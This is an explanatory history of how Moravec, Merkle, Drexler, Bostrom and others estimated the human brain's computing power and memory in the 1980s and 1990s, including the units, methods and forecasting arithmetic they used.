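# Estimates of the brain's computing power in nanotechnology and transhumanist writing, 1980s and 1990s

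## What it means to rate a brain in operations per second

In the 1980s and 1990s, a small group of writers on robotics, molecular nanotechnology and transhumanism estimated the computing power of the human brain. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of machines, including computers, with atomic precision. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. The writers wanted the estimates mostly for forecasting. Computers were getting faster at a fairly steady pace, so if the writers knew how fast a computer had to be to match a brain, they could work out roughly when one would exist. Their estimates ranged from about 10^12 to about 10^17 operations per second, a hundred-thousandfold difference, and much of that difference comes from what each writer chose to count.

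### The writers and where they published

Hans Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh and wrote *Mind Children* (1988), a book on the future of robots. Ralph Merkle was a computer scientist at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In 1986 Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of molecular nanotechnology according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005). That same year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for the technology. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote that history, set up the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in early 1998.

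Much of their work on the brain appeared in places that a neuroscientist would have had no reason to read. Merkle wrote about the brain's storage capacity in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) and its speed in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), both for the Foresight Institute's newsletter, *Foresight Update*. He posted the second article to sci.nanotech, a moderated discussion group on Usenet (a network of public bulletin boards that predates the web), on 16 June 1989, about two months before the newsletter printed it. The group's moderator had also reposted material from *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) that April, with permission.

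In the 1990s the discussion moved to the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. Bostrom thinks the list mattered more than the institute's conferences, and says many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there. On 23 March 1998 he announced the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* on the list, in a message headed *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*. The paper was Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The journal later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and copies of the paper circulate under both journal names.

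These writers read each other's work, so agreement between two of their estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Merkle cited *Mind Children* and thanked both Drexler and Moravec for comments, and Bostrom took one of his two brain figures from Moravec. There was also little outside work to check the estimates against. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found that the mainstream academic literature seldom addresses the question directly, and that many of the existing estimates are informal and do little to justify their methods.

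### Nerve cells and processors

The human brain has around 100 billion signalling cells, called neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and its tips meet other cells at junctions called synapses. The neuron's outer membrane has a small voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike, or nerve impulse, down the axon. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and slightly raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of this effect differs between synapses and changes with experience.

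A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. Estimates for the whole brain need an average rate, which is hard to determine, as is the number of synapses. Merkle used about 10 spikes per second and Bostrom about 100. A synapse operation is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. It is a physical event rather than a step in a computer program, and how much computing it amounts to is a separate question.

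Computer speed is measured in different units, including MIPS and FLOP/s. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step from a processor's fixed repertoire, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory or jumping to another place in the program. According to Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, a preview chapter of his next book, a personal computer ran at 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 MIPS in 1997. Most estimates since 2000 use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, does about 10^14 of these operations per second.

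The third unit, "ops" (operations per second), is looser, because writers differ on what counts as an operation. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the speed of the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training and a regular on the transhumanist lists of the 1990s, concedes in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that one instruction may not correspond to one floating-point operation, but argues that these estimates are meant only to give the right order of magnitude. That is reasonable when comparing computers with one another, but the problem is more serious for brains.

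### Why a brain has no instruction count

A processor's speed can be counted in MIPS because its designers specified its instructions and built in a clock. The brain has no such specification, and neuroscientists have found no set of basic steps in it. It isn't clear that they would recognise one if it were there. Carlsmith describes a test, published in 2017, in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose workings are completely known. They could measure anything they liked on the chip, yet the methods revealed some interesting structure without giving a meaningful account of how it processes information.

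Merkle considered rating the brain in mips or megaflops, as people rate an IBM PC or a Cray, but decided that neither unit suited it. He proposed two others: synapse operations per second and the total distance that all nerve impulses travel in a second. Elsewhere in the same article he used analog additions, floating-point operations (for a supercomputer that IBM was building) and gate operations (for a future desktop machine). He remarked that an analog addition seems intuitively more powerful than a synapse operation, so it would not be surprising if the brain performed fewer of them. Some of the disagreement between his results may therefore come from the difference in units. He gave his final range simply in "operations", and he put that word in quotation marks in the version for sci.nanotech.

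A brain's rating depends heavily on the measure chosen, as two of Moravec's figures show. He rates an entity by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, which puts the human brain at 100 million MIPS. He also estimates how well a human could mimic a general-purpose computer by working through its instructions, and puts the answer below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. The first rating is more than 10^14 times the second, though neither is a mistake. Ratings also differ for a machine built for a single task. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, calculated chess moves like a 3 million MIPS computer, while its general-purpose part could do only 1,000 MIPS.

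Carlsmith compares rating a brain in operations per second to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. Bridges can be built out of bricks, so the question is not absurd, but it has no answer until the asker says what the bricks are supposed to achieve. Carlsmith started his survey thinking that "the brain's FLOP/s" might have an agreed meaning he had not come across, and ended it thinking this much less likely. He sorts the possible meanings into four groups: the computing needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's own, or by a method that human engineers could actually find, and looser comparisons with manufactured computers. He is not sure which of them Moravec had in mind, though he finds some support for the first.

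In practice the writers of the 1980s and 1990s worked on three questions, each with its own method.

People interested in uploading, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, naturally ask how much computing it would take to copy the brain's parts. The counting method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each receives per second. The result is in synapse operations, so comparing it with a machine requires deciding how many machine operations each one counts as. Many writers say one, or a handful; the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in an upper bound of 2005, allowed a thousand. Estimators must also decide which parts matter, since glial cells, diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts between cells carry signals too. Carlsmith reports that when Sandberg and Bostrom considered different levels of detail in 2008, their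 requirements ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

A robot builder has less reason to care about the brain's parts and can ask how much computing it would take to match what the brain does. Retina scaling starts with the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job is fairly well understood. The amount of computing needed to reproduce the retina's output is multiplied by how much larger the brain is than the retina. The result depends on the quality of the program that stands in for the retina. If a programmer does the same job with a tenth of the instructions, the brain's rating falls tenfold, even though the brain hasn't changed.

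The energy method estimates how much activity the brain's energy supply permits. It divides the power that the brain consumes by the energy that one basic nerve event uses, which gives an upper limit on the number of such events per second. This limit does not apply to computing in general, because the energy used per event is a property of nerve fibres, and a different material could use more or less. The counting method's conversion problem also applies here, so a writer who thinks that each event is equivalent to ten machine operations has to multiply the limit by ten to express it in operations.

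If a counting method is sound and includes the right parts of the brain, a machine with the speed it estimates could do what a brain does, given suitable software. But a much slower machine might also do it, in a way that no brain does, so none of the methods gives the minimum computing power needed.

### From a brain figure to a date

In June 1989, while Merkle's article was circulating, a reader named Thomas Donaldson asked on a cryonics mailing list why the estimate mattered (cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival). Merkle quotes him in his reply, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989). Donaldson said he might find grounds to doubt the figure by a factor of ten, but he considered that trivia beside the question of the estimate's significance. For most of these writers, much of the significance was in predicting when computers would match the brain.

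Bostrom states the procedure in words: estimate the brain's capacity, extrapolate the growth of computer speed, and see when the one reaches the other. As a formula,

years to wait = doubling time × log2(required speed / present speed).

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the two speeds. In an example with invented round numbers, the best computer today runs at 10^12 operations per second and a brain needs 10^15, so the computer must become a thousand times faster. Ten doublings give a factor of 1,024, which is close enough. If speed doubles every 18 months, the wait is about fifteen years. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values, starting from the same computer.

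| Speed needed (ops) | Doublings | Wait if speed doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 10^15 | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 10^17 | 16.6 | 17 years | 25 years | 33 years |

The wait for computers to match the brain grows with the number of zeros in the brain estimate, so people could disagree widely about the brain and still forecast dates within a working lifetime of each other. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 doublings. Bostrom says that raising his own upper figure by a factor of ten would add three to five years. Donaldson was therefore right, at least for forecasting dates, that a factor of ten was trivia. Even the full spread of the group's estimates, from 10^12 to 10^17, comes to 16.6 doublings, or 17 to 25 years at the doubling times Bostrom used.

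The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, because it multiplies the whole wait. In the middle row of the table, choosing 24 months instead of 12 delays the date by ten years. Forecasters usually based the choice on Moore's law, though Bostrom admits in a note that it is unclear exactly what the law states. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Both statements were about how densely a maker can pack a chip. Bostrom proposes to keep the name for a slightly different claim, that computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar grows exponentially. Moravec thought that the doubling time was getting shorter. By his data, it was two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and one year by the late 1990s. A forecaster who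 assumes that the latest and fastest rate will last gets an earlier date than one who uses the long-run average, even if both use the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

The formula gives a date for human-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer whose raw speed matches some estimate for the brain. It leaves out software, memory, and the speed at which data can move inside the machine. Carlsmith understands data movement to be a tighter limit than raw speed in much actual work on AI and brain modelling.

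"Present speed" also depends on whose computer is meant. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer in the world, and added that researchers in artificial intelligence might wait up to another decade for a machine like it. Moravec had seen a similar gap open. He writes that military money gave AI researchers the use of $10,000,000 supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but that by the late 1980s they were working on $10,000 workstations. The amount they could spend on a machine fell a thousandfold, enough to offset ten doublings in efficiency, and by his account this cancelled nearly all the gains made. From 1960 to 1990 the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely that of an insect.

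## Moravec's estimates from 1974 to 1988

In the early 1970s Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford University, trying to make a computer see. He worked on one of these 1 MIPS machines, a PDP-10 from Digital Equipment Corporation, which was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the switching in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the PDP-10. He first wrote this up in 1974, and he remembers that people in the field thought the figure horribly pessimistic.

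In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay dated 12 May, Moravec (1976) argued that research on artificial intelligence had disappointed people largely because the computers were about a million times too slow. He supported this figure with two calculations, one for the visual system and one for all the neurons in the brain. Both reappear with the same results in *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978).

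### The visual system in PDP-10s

Moravec began with the retina and the layers near it, where neurons do fairly simple jobs such as picking out edges or detecting motion. He called one such job, applied across a whole image, a simple operator. In high-pass filtering, for example, a program subtracts from each point of an image the average brightness around it, so that edges stand out and uniform areas fade.

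He then needed to know how many operators the visual system applies each second. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points, or pixels. He put the thickness of the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight, at a thousand times the depth of the neurons that apply one operator. He assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina all the way through, which gives a thousand operators per image. The eye handles about ten images per second, so

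1,000 operators × 10 images per second = 10,000 operators per second, each on a million pixels.

On the PDP-10, a tightly written program needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels is about 16 times as many and would take 160 seconds. One machine therefore gets through 1/160 of an operator per second, and

10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1.6 million PDP-10s.

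Moravec then cut this total to 100,000 machines because a general-purpose computer can skip the parts of a picture where an operator has nothing useful to do. He described the cut as an order of magnitude, though it is a factor of 16, and he gave no measurement to support it.

The thousand operators look like the weakest input. Physiologists had studied the layers near the retina in some detail, but Moravec based his figure for the cortex only on its thickness and an assumption. He pointed out that the result also depends on how well people program the computers. Programmers using interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines. They would need far fewer if they took the PDP-10s apart and rewired the components for this one job, and in the 1977 version Moravec added "perhaps only one!" The same part of the brain could therefore be equivalent to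 anywhere from one to ten million PDP-10s.

### Forty billion neurons in bits per second

For the second calculation Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to nerve cells and computers alike, and he took one from information theory. He reasoned that things which compute a great deal change state in complicated and unexpected ways. A stationary rock is almost perfectly predictable, so it does very little computing. Suppose a system can move to any of N next states, and that state i has probability p_i. The information in the change, which he called compute energy, is

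compute energy = −Σ p_i log2(p_i) bits.

Dividing each term of the sum by the time that the change takes gives compute power, in bits per second. If all N states are equally likely and every change takes the same time t, this simplifies to

compute power = log2(N) / t.

The PDP-10 executes one of about 2^5 instructions each microsecond, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast stores for working values) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. Moravec considered this too high, because many sequences of instructions end in the same result. He therefore assumed that the order of instructions never matters. The million instructions executed in a second can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 18.5 million. Subtracting it leaves 8.5 million bits per second. Moravec added a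 little for data arriving from disks and rounded the total to at most 10^7 bits per second.

For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, although earlier in the same essay he had credited all animals of near-human intelligence with a hundred billion. Each neuron is either firing or not firing, and can change about once a millisecond. He also assumed that the processing happens in the neurons and their connections, not in molecules such as nucleic acids, and that evolution has used the neurons reasonably efficiently. He admitted that these assumptions were open to attack. If every neuron can change independently of the others, the brain has 2^(40 × 10^9) possible next states, and

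compute power = 40 × 10^9 bits / 10^-3 seconds = 40 × 10^12 bits per second.

Moravec called this about a million times the power of the PDP-10. Dividing by 8.5 million gives 4.7 million, but he intended only a rough comparison.

The simplified formula gives an upper limit, as Moravec said when he introduced it. A neuron that is equally likely to fire or not in each millisecond would fire 500 times a second on average, far above the rates that Merkle and Bostrom later used. At Merkle's 10 spikes per second, the chance of a spike in a given millisecond is one in a hundred, and the full formula gives 0.08 bits instead of 1. The total for the brain is then about 3 × 10^12 bits per second, a twelfth of Moravec's figure. At Bostrom's 100 spikes per second, the total is about half of Moravec's figure. Neurons also influence one another, which makes them more predictable and should lower the result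 further.

Unpredictability is also a doubtful measure of computing. A radio hissing between stations is very unpredictable, and by this measure it would probably outrank the pocket calculator that Moravec charted at roughly a thousand bits per second in the 1977 version. The calculation ignores synapses, so a neuron with ten thousand inputs counts for one bit, the same as a neuron with ten.

The biggest problem is the comparison with the computer, because Moravec rated the brain by its components and the PDP-10 by its instructions. He recognized this and calculated the machine's potential power if it could be rewired for each new task. A processor with 100,000 devices that each change state in 100 nanoseconds has a potential compute power of 10^5 / 10^-7 = 10^12 bits per second. Rated the same way, the brain is ahead by a factor of 40. The rest of the million-fold gap is computing power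 lost in making the computer easy to program. Moravec had a reason to count instructions, since AI researchers write programs and do not rewire machines, but the million-fold figure therefore depends as much on the programmable computers of the 1970s as on brains.

In the introductions of 1977 and 1978, Moravec wrote that he had derived the factor of one million in two different ways. The two results agree less closely than this suggests, because his first calculation covers only vision and gives 100,000 after his own discount. His chart places human vision at about a tenth of the whole human brain.

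### The brain's energy efficiency

Moravec next compared the brain's computing power with the energy it uses. At a given temperature, physics sets a minimum energy for each bit of information, because a weaker signal would disappear in the thermal noise. Moravec calculated that at 300 degrees above absolute zero, 40 × 10^12 bits per second require at least 1.66 × 10^-7 watts. (In 1977 he lowered this to 1.15 × 10^-7 watts because he had left out a factor of 1.44.) He took the brain's actual consumption to be about 40 watts and concluded that the brain is about 10^-8 times as efficient as physics allows. Dividing the minimum by 40 watts gives 4 × 10^-9, or 3 × 10^-9 with the later figure.

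The PDP-10 drew 10 kilowatts and rated 10^-18, but Moravec found individual circuits much better than whole computers. A standard logic gate of the time rated 10^-10, a hundred times worse than a neuron. Integrated injection logic, a newer kind of chip, was about equal to neurons. Experimental superconducting circuits were a thousand times better, not counting the refrigerator, which at room temperature would use 100 times as much energy as the circuits. He concluded that a million of the newer gates, with a trillion bits of slower storage, could probably be connected to behave like a human nervous system while using no more power than a brain. But he thought nobody had the means to design such a system within the next few years.

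Moravec used the 40-watt figure only to judge efficiency. He had already estimated 40 × 10^12 bits per second, so this is not an early case of the energy method.

### A million machines for a million dollars

Moravec expected computers to close the gap in about ten years. According to his price data, the cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years. In 1976, a small computer somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 when bought in quantity. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousand of them, and he thought human equivalence would take a million computers.

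The price had to fall a thousandfold, which would take fifteen years at the usual rate. Moravec estimated ten because he expected a hundredfold drop in the first five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into stoves, washing machines and cars. He had seen mass production cut the price of transistor radios that sharply, and thought the same was happening with pocket calculators. He then described a network through which a million processors could exchange messages, since separate computers would not be much use.

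Moravec writes that in 1974 he had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars over about ten years. The computer would also have been used to develop the algorithms as it grew.

### McCarthy's objections

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote about a page of comments on the essay in a file dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the essay. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, doubted its conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed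 them well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

McCarthy mostly disputed the conclusion Moravec wanted to draw from the brain estimate, rather than the estimate itself. In McCarthy's view, the field lacked the theory it needed for machine intelligence, and a computer as fast as the brain might be neither sufficient nor necessary. Moravec recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

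Moravec argued for more computing power largely because of how research gets done. He compared AI with the history of flight. A designer with a weak engine has to get nearly everything right before the aircraft leaves the ground. With enough power, "a shingle will fly" and the designer can learn the finer points from experience. He also claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, but that computers were too slow to run them.

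McCarthy called this claim "simply false" and argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture. By Moravec's numbers, applying all thousand operators to a million-pixel picture would take a PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10 model, it would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

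This objection is strong, because a computer too slow to see in real time can still show that a method works if somebody is willing to wait. Moravec nevertheless kept the sentence about brute force in the 1977 and 1978 versions, but he added an account of his own research that partly answers the objection. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera, and it took several minutes to process each frame. He often had to run tens of frames before he could tell whether a change had helped, so an experiment lasted hours. He could not reasonably try an idea that made the program 10 or 100 times slower, because the experiment would then have taken days or weeks.

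On this account, someone who already knew the right thousand operators could run them overnight, but could make little progress if they had to find them by trial and error. This is a decent argument for faster computers, but it also supports McCarthy's point, because it implies that researchers do not yet know the solution.

McCarthy wanted a discount larger than 16 for not applying every operator to every part of the picture, which would further reduce the estimate for vision. He also thought modern humans probably were the most intelligent individual animals. Moravec had written in 1976 that they probably were not, and in 1977 he changed "probably" to "perhaps". The sperm whale still ranks above the human on Moravec's chart because its brain is larger and his measure counts every extra neuron equally. Anyone who disagrees with that ranking has a reason to doubt that bits per second are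 a good measure of intelligence.

### Retina scaling in *Mind Children*

By the mid-1980s Moravec had given up hope of a dedicated AI supercomputer, and he decided to make the argument more carefully in a book, *Mind Children* (1988). There he based his estimate on the retina instead of a count of neuron states. He says he compared the retina's known functions with roughly equivalent steps in computer vision, and found that detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take 10^9 operations per second. From this he extrapolated to 10^13 for the whole brain. In an essay in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, he converted the same figures into hardware, writing that one Cray 2, then among the world's leading supercomputers, could replace a retina and ten thousand could emulate a brain.

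His later writing shows how the retina figure breaks down. In the preview chapter of 1998, Moravec has the retina making a million edge and motion detections per image, at about ten images per second, and he allows about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The 1976 essay already contains nearly the same number, so Moravec's estimate of the computation needed for one detection had barely changed in twenty years. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one operator to a million pixels, so applying it ten times a second would take 1,600 machines. At a million instructions per second each, they would execute 1.6 × 10^9 instructions per second, or 160 instructions per pixel for each application.

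His figures for the brain are therefore closer to one another than they look in their different units. The last column of the table gives each figure in instructions per second, based on a million instructions per second and 8.5 bits per instruction for the PDP-10. It counts each of Moravec's "operations" as one instruction.

| Estimate | Part covered | Moravec's figure | Instructions per second |
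|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, switching operations | Whole brain | 10^12 operations per second | 10^12 |
| 1976, picture operators | Visual system | 100,000 to 1.6 million PDP-10s | 10^11 to 1.6 × 10^12 |
| 1976, neuron states | Whole brain | 40 × 10^12 bits per second | about 5 × 10^12 |
| 1988, retina scaling | Whole brain | 10^13 operations per second | 10^13 |

In 2004 Moravec said that he had scaled from 10^9 to 10^13 operations per second by neuron count, but the usual neuron numbers give a factor of about 1,000, not 10,000. In 1998 he estimated that the retina has about 100 million neurons, and the brain has around 100 billion. Scaling by those numbers gives 10^12 operations per second for the whole brain, a tenth of what he published.

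Two explanations would fit the arithmetic, but both are guesses. Moravec may have used a lower count for the retina. Ten million cells, the number of light-sensitive rods and cones in his 1976 essay, would give a factor of exactly 10,000. Or he may have compromised between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes, since 10,000 is halfway between them in powers of ten. He switched to scaling by volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the factor to 100,000. His 2004 recollection does not help to choose between the explanations because he gave no neuron numbers. The missing factor of ten would make little difference to the date he forecast for a $10,000 computer with this speed, which already ranged from 2020 to 2030.

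The method also depends on the rest of the brain resembling the retina. In 1976 Moravec extrapolated from the retina's workload only to the visual cortex, which handles the same kind of signal. In 1988 he extrapolated to the whole brain, including the parts used for planning, memory and language. No equivalent programs existed to compare those parts with.

### One retinal cell on a Cray

Three years before *Mind Children*, John Stevens, an associate professor of physiology and biomedical engineering, reached a very different conclusion about the retina and the Cray. He wrote in the April 1985 issue of the computer magazine *Byte* that simulating 10 milliseconds of a single retinal nerve cell's activity would mean solving about 500 simultaneous nonlinear differential equations 100 times, which would take a Cray at least several minutes. Because the retina has ten million or more such cells,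 he estimated that doing the same for the whole retina would take at least a hundred years of Cray time. Creationists have circulated the passage as evidence of design, and the website Creation Moments quotes it.

The arithmetic is consistent, since ten million cells at five minutes each take 95 years. But that covers only 10 milliseconds, so one second of sight would take close to 10,000 years. Moravec thought one Cray 2 could match a retina in real time. The two claims differ by a factor of about 3 × 10^11. Even if Stevens had an older, slower Cray in mind, that would explain only a tiny part of the difference.

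Most of it comes from the task. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies from place to place and depends on channels in the membrane that open and close. To simulate this, a modeller typically divides the cell into many small pieces, writes equations for each, and solves them all again at every small time step. A hundred solutions in 10 milliseconds is one every tenth of a millisecond. The result is a detailed history of what happened inside the cell.

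Moravec wanted to reproduce only a cell's output. If that output indicates how much brighter one patch of the image is than its surroundings, a program can subtract the average brightness around the patch from the brightness of the patch, without calculating voltages along the cell's dendrites. Similarly, simulating the voltage at every transistor in a pocket calculator as it adds two and three would take an enormous number of operations, but a computer can add the numbers in a single instruction.

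The Creation Moments page includes both kinds of figure. Besides quoting Stevens, it reports that computer scientists had estimated ten billion calculations per second in the retina. A machine doing a billion operations per second would need ten seconds to do the calculations for one second of sight. Stevens's figures imply 10,000 years for the same second, but both numbers could be right.

A modeller who simulates cells needs to know their anatomy and chemistry but not what they are for. A programmer who matches the output can do without the anatomy and chemistry but has to know which features of the output matter. If the retina does useful work besides detecting edges and motion, Moravec's programs leave that work out and 10^9 is too low. Stevens's figure isn't a minimum, because a modeller could divide the cell more coarsely and use less computing.

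Teeters and Werblin (1991), in *Real-time simulation of the retina allowing visualization of each processing stage*, built a model of the retina from neurophysiological data and ran it in real time on PIPE, a special-purpose image-processing computer. The model's stages correspond to the computations of the retina's cells, so a viewer could watch the image change from one stage to the next. This is closer to the biology than Moravec's edge detectors, which only had to get the final output right. The model's speed supports Moravec's view that a machine can do the retina's work without the centuries of computing that Stevens described. It is weaker support for the figure of 10^9, because the speed of a special-purpose machine does not translate directly into instructions on a general-purpose one.

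## Brain figures in nanotechnology writing, 1986 to 1988

Moravec wanted a brain figure to tell AI researchers how much computing power to ask for. Writers on molecular nanotechnology expected builders to have more than enough one day, and wanted the figure for other reasons. With it, they could calculate how far a computer built with atomic precision would outperform a brain, as Merkle did for a desktop machine in 1989. The number of parts in a brain also indicated roughly how small an artificial one could be. People who planned to have their brains frozen wanted to know whether a future machine could scan a preserved brain and run it, which depends on how much information a brain holds and how fast it works.

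### Drexler's million-fold speed

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished bulk technology, which handles huge numbers of atoms at once, from molecular technology, which would handle them one by one. The chips of the mid-1980s were still bulk technology. They had put the power of a room-sized computer of the early 1950s into a pocket-sized one, but each transistor contained trillions of atoms. As evidence that much smaller machines can work, Drexler pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells by following instructions stored on RNA.

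Biochemists in 1986 could not predict how a natural protein chain would fold, and some had little hope of designing new proteins soon. Drexler replied that engineers only need to design proteins that fold predictably, which ought to be easier than predicting how natural ones fold. He expected engineers to use these proteins as the first molecular tools and to build computer circuits with the tools that followed. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested in the foreword to Drexler's book that people might then assemble intelligent machines from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel. A trillion processors is about ten for each neuron in the brain.

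A rough calculation shows how the size of its devices would affect the size of an artificial brain. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, at the high end of the estimates of the time, replacing each with a single transistor of a trillion atoms would take 10^27 atoms. Silicon has about 5 × 10^22 atoms per cubic centimetre, so the transistors alone would fill 20 litres, about fifteen times the volume of a brain. Devices of a million atoms each would fill 0.02 cubic centimetres. One device is surely too little to replace a synapse, but a thousand of these smaller devices per synapse would still fill only 20 cubic centimetres, about half the volume of a golf ball, plus wiring.

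In his chapter on thinking machines, Drexler concluded that an artificial brain could run about a million times faster than a natural one. At that speed, it would do a year of human thinking in 32 seconds. Ordinary figures for nerves and electronics give the same factor. The fastest nerve fibres carry impulses at about 100 metres per second, while electrical signals in a wire travel at 10^8 metres per second or more. A synapse takes roughly a thousandth of a second to pass on a signal, while a fast transistor can switch in a billionth of a second.

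This argument concerns a copy of the brain with the same parts connected in the same way. The speedup depends on how much faster each part could be, so the argument does not need an estimate of the brain's operations per second. The number of synapses affects the copy's size but not its speed, as long as every synapse gets its own hardware. If one fast processor did the work of a million synapses in turn, the copy would lose its whole speed advantage.

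Heat is a more serious difficulty. If each event in the copy used as much energy as it does in a brain, a millionfold speed-up would need a million times the power. Moravec assumed that the brain uses 40 watts, so the copy would need 40 megawatts, in a machine that might fit in a hand. But he also calculated that the physical minimum for the brain's information processing, as he measured it, was only about 10^-7 watts. At a million times the speed, that minimum would be roughly a tenth of a watt. Physics would therefore allow such a machine to run cool, but whether engineers could build one depends on where their devices' power use would fall between these two figures.

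The speed-up would also apply only to thinking, so a fast mind working on a new drug would still have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

### What Merkle found in the memory literature

Two years later Merkle asked how many bytes a brain stores. He started with three kinds of estimate, which differed by a factor of up to a hundred billion.

The largest estimate, 10^20 bits, came from *The Computer and the Brain* by John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first modern computers. Merkle describes it as an estimate of all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime. A lifetime is about 2 × 10^9 seconds, so with 100 billion neurons this is about half a bit per neuron per second, with nothing ever lost. Merkle thought the estimate was almost certainly too high, which seems right, because the number of signals that pass through a system is a poor guide to how many it keeps.

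The second approach was to count synapses and assume that each stores a few bits. Estimates of the number of synapses ran from 10^13 to 10^15, so estimates of memory in bits covered roughly the same range. Merkle objected that the brain is highly redundant and poorly understood, so some synapses may add nothing to its memory capacity.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer avoided the problem by ignoring the brain's parts. (He is not Rolf Landauer, the physicist who worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase a bit.) He worked at Bell Communications Research, which had close ties to Bell Labs, where Claude Shannon had developed information theory to analyse telephone lines. According to Merkle, Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and measured what went in and what came out.

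The data came from experiments by Landauer and many others. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, and were tested after anything from minutes to days. Many tests used true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. To allow for lucky or intelligent guesses, the researchers often gave the same test to people who had never seen the material, and counted only the difference between the two groups' scores. Landauer then divided the amount remembered by the time people spent memorising, and got close to two bits per second whether the material was visual, verbal or musical.

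### How a test score becomes a number of bits

Some estimates of memory in bits start from scores on picture tests. Lionel Standing describes a test of this general kind that Shepard published in 1967. People looked at 612 pictures for about six seconds each. Immediately afterwards, they saw pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and picked the old one 98% of the time.

Here is one simple way to do the conversion. Imagine that memory gives every picture a random code of b bits and keeps a list of the codes it has seen. A new picture will match one of the 612 stored codes by accident with a probability of about 612 / 2^b. When that happens both pictures in the pair look familiar, so the person has to guess, and is wrong half the time. An error rate of 2% therefore means

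½ × 612 / 2^b = 0.02,

which makes b about 14 bits. Spread over six seconds of looking, that is 2.3 bits per second.

The result depends on how efficiently the memory stores its codes. A plain list wastes space, and the most compact scheme that gives the same score needs fewer than 5 bits per picture, or 0.8 bits per second. The result also depends on the test. If the new pictures had been near copies of the old ones, people would have needed to store more detail to score 98%. Shepard's test could not detect whether they had stored that detail. Scores like these can therefore be used to estimate how much information is enough to pass, but people may well retain more.

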